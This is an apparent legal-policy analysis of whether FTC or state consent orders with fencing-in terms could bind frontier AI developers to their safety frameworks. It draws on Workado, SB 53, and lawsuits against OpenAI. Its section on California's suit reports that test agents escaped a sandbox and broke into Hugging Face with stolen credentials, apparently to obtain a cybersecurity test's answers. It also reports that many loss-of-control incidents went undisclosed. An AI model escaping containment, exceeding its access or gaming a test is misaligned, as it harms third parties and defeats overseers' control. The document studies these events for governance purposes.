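# Whether Consent Orders with Fencing-In Terms Could Bind Frontier AI Developers to Safety Commitments

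## Consent orders and fencing-in terms

A consent order is an order that a company accepts to settle a government case against it, usually without admitting that it broke the law. The order binds the company for years, often two decades. Many US consent orders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception. The Justice Department and state attorneys general obtain others. FTC orders today generally contain fencing-in terms, which add prohibitions or requirements beyond a ban on the unlawful conduct itself, so that the company cannot reach the same result another way.

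Consent orders might hold frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to their safety commitments. A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise about how it will test, secure, monitor, release or halt its models. In most cases, a developer can replace its published safety policy with a weaker one without anyone's permission. Under a consent order it would need permission, because only the agency or court that issued the order can amend it or end it early. That body may agree to do so. The FTC, for example, has set aside its own order against the AI company Rytr, as the law firm Hogan Lovells reported. An order therefore protects much better against a change of mind at the company than against one in the government.

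### Four forms of order

People use "consent order" and "consent decree" loosely for at least four instruments, which differ most in what happens when a company violates one.

The FTC issues administrative orders without a judge, but it cannot impose a fine when one is breached. The government has to sue in a federal district court, which sets a civil penalty for each violation and can add injunctions (FTC, 2025).

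A federal consent decree records the same kind of bargain, but a judge enters it, and a company that disobeys it is in contempt of court. The Justice Department settles competition cases this way. The FTC has increasingly used such decrees since the 1980s, according to *FTC Consumer Protection Orders* (2025) by Villafranco and deLorimier, two lawyers who defend companies before the agency.

State attorneys general can seek similar consent judgments in state courts. Some states, including California, allow civil penalties as well as contempt for violations.

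An out-of-court assurance, which New York calls an assurance of discontinuance, is a written promise that an attorney general accepts instead of suing. If the company breaks the promise, the attorney general still has to sue, but New York law treats proof of the breach as proof that the company broke the underlying law unless the company can rebut it.

| Form | Who issues it | Who enforces it | Sanction for breach | Usual duration |
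|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC administrative order | The Commission | The FTC or the Justice Department, by suing in federal court | Civil penalty for each violation, plus injunctions | 20 years by default |
| Federal consent decree | A federal judge | The agency that brought the case, before the same court | Contempt | Seven to 10 years in Justice Department competition cases; no end date in FTC cases unless the order sets one |
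| State consent judgment | A state judge | The state attorney general | Contempt, and in some states civil penalties | No standard term |
| Out-of-court assurance | No court or agency; the company signs and the attorney general accepts | The attorney general, by a new lawsuit | The breach counts as evidence in that lawsuit | No standard term |

The federal durations come from a commentary critical of the FTC, Bloomberg Law's *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026), but the FTC's own documents give the same durations for its orders. Even an assurance would take a safety commitment out of the developer's sole control. But a state would have to win a new case before a developer that broke its assurance paid anything, and a frontier model can be obsolete by the time such a case ends.

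### From investigation to expiry

An FTC order begins with an investigation, which the agency normally keeps confidential. Its consumer protection staff can demand documents, testimony and written answers. If they think they have a case, they draft a complaint and show it to the company before the Commission issues it, and the two sides bargain from that draft.

A small recent case shows the sequence. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), a notice explaining the proposed settlement, sets out the allegations. Workado had advertised accuracy above 98 percent on all types of text. According to the complaint, the underlying model's developers had trained or tuned it to classify only academic writing, and its accuracy on other AI-generated text was around 53 percent. Workado neither admitted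 nor denied these allegations.

Under the FTC's procedural rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a company that settles waives any further procedural steps and all right to challenge the order in court. In return, it may state that its signature admits no violation. If the meaning of a term is later disputed, the complaint can help to interpret it, but no understanding outside the order and the signed agreement can vary or contradict the term. This is a serious constraint on drafting safety commitments. If a developer and the agency's lawyers agree during negotiations on what "adequate testing" means but leave the meaning out of the text, the agency cannot later use that conversation to change what the order requires.

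The Commission must find "reason to believe" that the company broke the law before it issues the complaint, a much lower standard than proof. It publishes the agreement for comment, normally for 30 days, which the FTC's *Rules of Practice Amendments* (1999) cut from 60. It then either withdraws from the agreement or makes the order final.

In the Workado case, two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make the company submit its detector to independent testing. The Commission declined. In replies published with its *Decision and Order* of August 2025, it said that the ban on unsupported claims already dealt adequately with the conduct in the complaint. Outsiders can therefore comment on an order but take no part in negotiating it. The FTC judged the remedy against its own allegations, which concerned advertising,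 and limited the terms to advertising.

The final text can also differ from its public description. The May notice listed a duty to post the evidence for any accuracy claim on Workado's website. The final order contains no such provision, although its first paragraph still refers to one by title.

Once an order is final, the company has to report on how it is complying. The default deadline is 60 days after the company receives the order, but an order can set its own timetable. Workado's first report was due after a year, followed by annual reports for the next three years. Workado's order lasts 20 years, until August 2045. If the government sues over a violation before then, the 20 years start again from the date of the suit, unless the suit fails.

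The 20-year default dates from 1995, when the FTC wrote it into its rules. Until then, the main terms of an administrative order had no end date, and a company could escape them only if it petitioned successfully or the Commission reopened the matter itself (FTC, 1995). Google, Meta, Snap, Uber and X are all under 20-year orders. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has told staff to review the default, and he told the news service MLex (2026) that his own orders "haven't all been 20" years.

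### The parts of an order

An order begins with definitions, which determine much of its reach. The Workado complaint concerned one text detector, but the order covers any product that detects, or purports to detect, AI-generated content, including images. When the FTC announced the final order, it described this as covering any AI content detection product. The definition works as a fencing-in term, although that phrase does not appear in the order.

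Next comes the ban on the challenged conduct. Workado may not make a claim about how well a covered product works unless the claim is not misleading and the company already holds competent and reliable evidence for it. A recordkeeping term spells out what it must keep when it relies on such evidence:

- the testing protocols and the reasons for choosing its methods and metrics
- the test data and where they came from
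- any steps taken to keep training data and test data from overlapping
- the reasoning for why the test data suit the product's expected uses

Anyone who evaluates AI models would recognize this list, which shows that the FTC can write fairly exact terms about the evidence behind a model's measured performance. But the company must hold evidence only when it makes a claim. If Workado stops advertising its accuracy, the order does not require it to test anything. A frontier developer under a similar order could comply by saying less about safety, which is nearly the opposite of what most people who want such orders intend.

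The remaining terms help the FTC monitor compliance. Workado must email its customers about the settlement, give copies of the order to its managers and answer written requests from the FTC within 10 days. FTC staff may pose as customers and may interview employees who agree to it.

Larger privacy and security orders add a required program and an assessor, an outside party who examines and reports on the company's compliance. According to Villafranco and deLorimier, a company in a privacy case usually has to run a comprehensive privacy program, train its staff every year and pay for an assessor approved by FTC staff, who reports every year or two on gaps and weaknesses. Two other practitioners, Bridegan and Karman, explain in *You Settled With the FTC; Now Comes a 20-Year Consent Decree* (2026) that the assessor must also do its own testing and sampling and may not simply take management's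 word. A promise such as "we test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" would need terms of this sort, because these terms require work whether or not the company advertises anything.

### What fencing-in adds

Suppose a firm advertises that its kitchen water filter removes 99 percent of lead, without ever having tested it. An order limited to that violation would forbid only that claim about that filter. The firm could then make the same claim about its shower filter without violating the order. The FTC would need a new investigation and complaint, and it ordinarily could not get a civil penalty for a first offense under the general ban on deception.

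The order could also forbid the firm from misrepresenting any product it sells. Lying about the shower filter was already illegal for any firm, but now it would also breach the order and carry a penalty for each violation. A stricter term might require an independent laboratory test before the firm makes any performance claim, a test the law may not require of its competitors. If the firm skipped the test, it would breach the order even if the claim turned out to be true.

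In a policy statement in the Federal Register (1995), the FTC distinguished "core" provisions, which forbid conduct that would be unlawful for anyone, from "supplemental" provisions, which restrict otherwise lawful conduct or impose duties that the law does not. It conceded that the line is not always clear in consumer protection orders. The filter example shows why, because the ban on misdescribing any product is core by this definition but still reaches well past the original wrong. For competition orders, the FTC said in the same statement that it can win an enforcement case by showing that the company did not comply with a term, without proving that the conduct was illegal.

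The phrase "fencing in" comes from the Supreme Court. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the Court upheld an order that covered other products as well as the one advertised, and said that companies caught violating the Act "must expect some fencing in". The terms must still be reasonably related to the unlawful practice.

Fencing-in terms are attractive for AI safety because developers replace their models within months, so an order about one named model would soon have no effect. A fencing-in term could forbid a developer that had misdescribed one model's safety testing from misdescribing the testing of any model, including future ones, and could require it to finish and record the tests before release. Villafranco and deLorimier object to this breadth. They argue that fencing-in terms are often overbroad, because they cover products that do not exist yet, and vague, because a company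 cannot tell which implied claims the FTC will read into an advertisement or how much evidence it will want. They also argue that the terms raise a company's costs above those of its rivals. They are advocates for the companies, but the point about rivals has some force in AI, where an order would bind one developer but not its competitors.

### Why both sides settle

In 1914, the FTC could do little more than order a company to stop. A company that ignored the order faced no penalty unless a court affirmed it and the company then disobeyed the court. Congress added civil penalties for violating the agency's orders in 1938, and in 1973 it raised them and let the FTC sue over violations without going through the Justice Department. Those changes made orders more useful to the agency, and settling is the easier way to get one. It avoids a contested case, which involves a trial before an administrative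 law judge, an appeal to the full Commission, and then possibly review by a court of appeals and the Supreme Court. Because the company also waives judicial review, an administrative order can take effect without a court approving its breadth.

Companies settle to avoid the publicity, cost and internal disruption of a fight. They also avoid admitting wrongdoing, which matters especially to a company that expects private lawsuits over the same events. A company that settles can also negotiate the wording. Bridegan and Karman advise companies to insist on precise definitions and to press for terms that end early if they comply. They add that the main costs come after the settlement, which often surprises companies, and that outside assessments are usually the largest of these costs.

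A frontier developer would make the same calculation. It has no reason to accept 20 years of outside testing unless fighting the case looks worse, so the terms a government can obtain depend heavily on the strength of its draft complaint, however important the safety commitment may be.

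## What AI developers have promised and what already binds them

Most of the promises a government might want to put into an order are in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link a model's capabilities or risks to required safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025.

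### How the promises are worded

Some passages in these documents describe the companies' current practices. OpenAI writes that its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "are protected through encryption (at rest and in transit)". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) states that "we continually test our safeguards against AI misuse". A government could check either statement against the company's records for the day it appeared. If the statement was false, the company misdescribed its own conduct, and consumer protection law already covers that sort of claim. But a true statement that a company encrypts its weights today does not oblige it to continue.

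Conditional promises do cover future conduct, but their conditions are their weak point. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it calls its finding on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold a "holistic judgment".

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only under two conditions. First, it must have, or be about to have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that comes with a dramatic speed-up in AI progress. Second, it must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead,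 so a government trying to enforce it would have to prove what Anthropic believed about its rivals' unreleased models.

Developers do sometimes find that their own conditions have been met. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI based that conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. The announcement is some evidence of good faith, but it also shows how hard it would be for an outsider to prove that a threshold had been crossed if the company denied it. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally do not say how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

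Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Because an aim is weaker than a promise, the company would be hard to fault if it did not share the information.

Goals can still be more specific than promises. Anthropic keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which its policy describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, by January 1, 2027. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that it had finished in October 2026. The goal could go into a consent order almost unchanged because it has a subject, a deadline and a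 standard of comparison. OpenAI, by contrast, says only that it "may" seek input from external experts, which does not commit it to doing so.

The routine commitments are the easiest to enforce. Anthropic says it will publish a risk report every three to six months, which an enforcer could check from the publication dates alone. It also says it will publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analyzed in public. That 30-day period starts only when Anthropic makes the determination.

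### Who can change them

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. Anthropic has committed to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. It issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

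OpenAI lets any of several senior officials or its Safety Advisory Group propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and its legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so a weaker rule could apply for weeks before anyone outside the company knew about it.

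These are real internal checks, but nobody outside either company has a veto. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, according to its review of its first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That may well have been sensible, but under a consent order the three-day delay would have been a violation, and Anthropic could not have extended the deadline on its own.

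All three developers also leave themselves room to respond to less careful rivals. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported in 2025 that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic may justify going ahead with a model partly by arguing that competitors impose much of the risk anyway. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

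### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

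In May 2025, Anthropic made a smaller change, to a footnote about which attackers its "ASL-3" security standard had to keep out. The old text made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision and argued that the models concerned did not warrant protection against either group. Eight days later, it put the standard into effect for the first time.

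Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise to pause and replaced it in part with the conditional promise about having a clear lead. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

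The argument is serious and applies directly to consent orders, which by design commit only one company. A developer that has rewritten its main safety policy to avoid being bound alone will not easily accept such a commitment in a settlement.

In November 2026, Anthropic stopped general releases of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), although no promise in its framework specifically required this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's latest steps as voluntary and unilateral, and said the company hopes "to formalize" them over time. Until it formalizes them, Anthropic can resume releases whenever it chooses.

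In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under its *Preparedness Framework*, because in its view such risks did not fit the framework's criteria. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". A year later OpenAI included the closely related risk of "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with a European code of practice that lists that risk. OpenAI calls its work on this risk exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Still, an outside rule led OpenAI to cover the subject again after the company had dropped it from the *Preparedness Framework*.

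### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration also obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments covered areas such as adversarial testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether all 16 companies had kept them.

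The eight commitments included no criteria for judging whether a company had kept them, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

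These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence of compliance, and they have good reasons not to disclose how they guard model weights. Some of them build few or no models. The low security score is therefore only weak evidence that the weights were badly protected, though it is much better evidence that the public could not tell how well they were protected. Wang and colleagues identify the lack of any mechanism for monitoring the promises as the key design flaw, and they recommend commitments that are precise, aimed at particular companies and publicly verifiable. A consent order can be precise and aimed at a particular company, and an assessor can verify compliance, although perhaps not in public.

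The Trump administration obtained a new set of promises on September 29, 2026. The leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that President Trump uses for AI in general. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, uses the name "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" for what appears to be the same document. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

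1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not break into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
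4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams that run the controls, receives their reports and the auditors', and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

The accord provides for more checking than the 2023 commitments did, and its third layer resembles the assessor in an FTC privacy order. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

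### What statutes already require

California has turned part of this into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The act's main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also regularly send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

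Because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, a developer that breaks a promise in its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban overlaps with the consumer protection law used in recent suits over allegedly false safety claims.

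The statute leaves a large gap, however, because it specifies the subjects a framework must address but mostly lets developers decide how strict the framework should be. A developer that finds a safeguard too costly can weaken its framework, explain why within 30 days and comply with the weaker version. The maximum penalty for one violation is also small, at no more than 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest company these duties cover.

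Developers also influence which of their promises they have a duty to keep. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. It keeps the *Preparedness Framework* separate, partly to cover practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. The duty to follow a published framework therefore probably applies most clearly to the documents written for regulators. The more ambitious promises are mainly in other documents, which the ban on misleading statements may cover but the duty to follow a framework may not.

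New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the amendments removed that ban. The amended act requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Without the ban, neither state sets a general safety standard that a model must meet before release.

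Federal law could still displace both statutes. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can preempt state law, and several proposals would have it do so. One was a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that it was clearly better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so many state rules. His comparison assumes that the state laws were still in force in late October. If Congress did preempt them, a state order resting on SB 53 would lose its legal basis, while one resting on general consumer protection law might survive, depending on the bill's wording.

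### What an order would add

SB 53 gives every large developer the same duties and lets each write its own framework. An order could impose a specific duty on one company, such as requiring Anthropic to keep publishing its risk reports at least every six months, or requiring OpenAI to obtain the outside testing that its framework says it "may" seek. The EU AI Act and OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware also impose duties, but neither is a ready substitute for an order that holds a company to one of these promises.

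An order could also change who does the checking. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. It guarantees a full external review of a risk report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic's officers, board or trust decide whether those conditions are met, and Anthropic selects the reviewers with the trust's approval. An assessor under an order would follow the order's schedule and report to the agency as well as to the company.

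A consent decree, unlike an FTC administrative order, would also put the developer under a judge's supervision. An agency could enforce the decree by returning to the court that entered it, while California's attorney general would have to file a new lawsuit to punish a breach of SB 53.

A limit on how developers can revise their safety frameworks would add the most, but it would also be the hardest term to draft. A term that froze a framework on the day of settlement would have covered Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause. But it would also have required permission for the April 2026 revision, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. An order could instead let the developer strengthen its framework freely and require permission only to weaken it. Someone would then have to decide which changes weaken it, and the May 2025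 footnote suggests that this should not be the developer. Anthropic described that change as minor, but it removed whole groups of potential thieves from those its security had to stop.

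## How a broken safety promise could lead to an order

Under most US law, breaking a public promise is not illegal in itself. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework is a narrow exception, since the developer writes the framework. A government that wants an order usually has to base a broader legal claim on the broken promise, and the claim it chooses affects what the order can contain.

### Deception

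Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC has to show that a company said or left out something, that this was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

The FTC has long applied this test to promises about privacy and security. In 2010 Twitter settled a case over its privacy policy without admitting the FTC's allegations. The policy told users that the company had measures to protect their information from intruders. The FTC alleged that hackers had taken administrative control of Twitter because the company lacked basic precautions, such as requiring hard-to-guess administrative passwords. A claim that a developer misdescribed how it protects its model weights would be much the same.

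A deception claim is strongest against statements about what a company does now. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because the government has to show either that the company had no real basis for the promise when it made it, or that it kept publishing the promise after it had stopped keeping it. A developer that drops a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, is fairly safe from a deception claim about what it does afterwards. The FTC did act in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data customers had given it under the old ones. But few people give a developer anything comparable because of its safety framework.

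### Unfairness

An unfairness claim does not require any statement by the developer, so a developer could not avoid one by saying less about safety. Under the FTC Act, the agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency use this test against a hotel group after hackers had broken into its systems three times. The court did not accept the hackers' crimes as an excuse for the company's weak security.

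Here a safety commitment would serve mainly as evidence. If a developer promised a safeguard and then skipped it, the promise would suggest the developer knew about the risk and thought the safeguard was feasible.

Showing injury is the difficult part. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior, but that most of those examined so far are not known to have harmed anyone. The words "likely to cause" cover future injury, but they fit poorly with a small chance of catastrophe, which is the risk most safety frameworks address. The current Commission, which set aside the Rytr order, seems unlikely to read them broadly enough to cover it.

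### State unfair-competition law and public nuisance

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection statutes, some of which reach further than the FTC Act. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the attorney general does not have to prove that anyone relied on the false statement. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, the state can use it to sue over violations of almost any other law, probably including SB 53. "Unfair" is the broadest of the three terms and the least settled, because California courts have used several different tests for it.

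Public nuisance, an older doctrine, covers substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. The state does not have to prove a false statement, a sale or a customer. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the hazard. This remedy suits AI safety well because it deals with a continuing danger, whereas a deception order deals mainly with what a company says about that danger.

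Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond cases like blocked roads and polluted rivers. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids. No appeals court appears to have applied nuisance law to AI training or testing.

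### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026. The case arose from an intrusion in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have been isolated from the internet. Agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

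The complaint says about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

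OpenAI does not dispute the core facts. In an August report, it acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of its own research infrastructure. The legal dispute is about whether OpenAI misled the public and whether its way of testing was unlawful. California alleges both "based on information and belief", and no court has ruled on either.

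The statements that California calls misleading are about how OpenAI develops and tests its models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that:

- it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight
- it monitored its models robustly
- its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage

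California alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed the safeguards of its public models when it experimented. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. The state's best evidence may be OpenAI's own account that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That account is hard to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight, if OpenAI made one in those terms.

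The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. One of these was the *Preparedness Framework*, which called for continuous, robust monitoring, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the filing. SB 53's duty to follow a framework may not cover that document, but the Unfair Competition Law can apply to any document that misleads the public. The complaint's first page cites that law and the Civil Code's nuisance provision, but not SB 53.

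Another allegation concerns incidents that OpenAI did not disclose publicly. Xinhua reported that OpenAI told the attorney general's office about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The omission would matter most if OpenAI had given the impression that the public list was complete.

California wants an injunction against the practices it calls unlawful, abatement of the nuisance, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. As news reports describe it, this relief does not specify how isolated a test environment must be, who would check it, or whether OpenAI would have to halt a test when monitoring fails. A judge could settle those details after a trial, or the two sides could negotiate them.

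OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI says that since July it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. It also says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, but the complaint describes that engagement as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

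### Florida, the eight states and the FTC

Other states had acted earlier. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of evidence, including records of earlier intrusions and of any staff concerns about the safety of its tests. California's attorney general is a Democrat, so this sort of enforcement has come from both parties.

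The letter also asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it can run them responsibly. This request shows a danger of broad remedies. Developers use these evaluations to find out how dangerous a model is, and their safety frameworks depend on the results. An order that banned the tests outright would remove one hazard but leave the company, and everyone else, knowing less about its models. A term that set conditions for testing would be much better.

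Florida was the first state to ask a court to restrict how OpenAI develops its models. Its suit, filed on June 1, originally concerned ChatGPT as a product. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims against five OpenAI entities and Altman personally, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state asked for damages, an injunction, surrender of profits and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

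On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The motion cites the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The injunction would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, restrict the chatbot's human-like manner and forbid OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

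The ban on misrepresentation would be easy to defend, since state law already forbids deception. The limit on development would be much harder to defend. A temporary injunction comes before trial, so Florida has to persuade a judge that it is likely to win and that waiting would do serious harm. It also has to connect a limit on training future models to a lawsuit that began with how OpenAI designed and sold a chatbot.

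Florida argues in its motion that OpenAI has in effect already agreed to be bound, because the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI replied that it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A developer can sincerely want rules for everyone and still refuse to be the only one bound, as Anthropic has.

In October, eight more states sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. These suits could produce strong terms on how a chatbot interacts with teenagers, but they would give a court little reason to regulate how OpenAI contains experimental models.

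The only reported ruling in these state cases is procedural. In September a federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling did not address whether OpenAI broke the law. By early December there was no public sign of a decision on Florida's motion or of settlement talks with any state.

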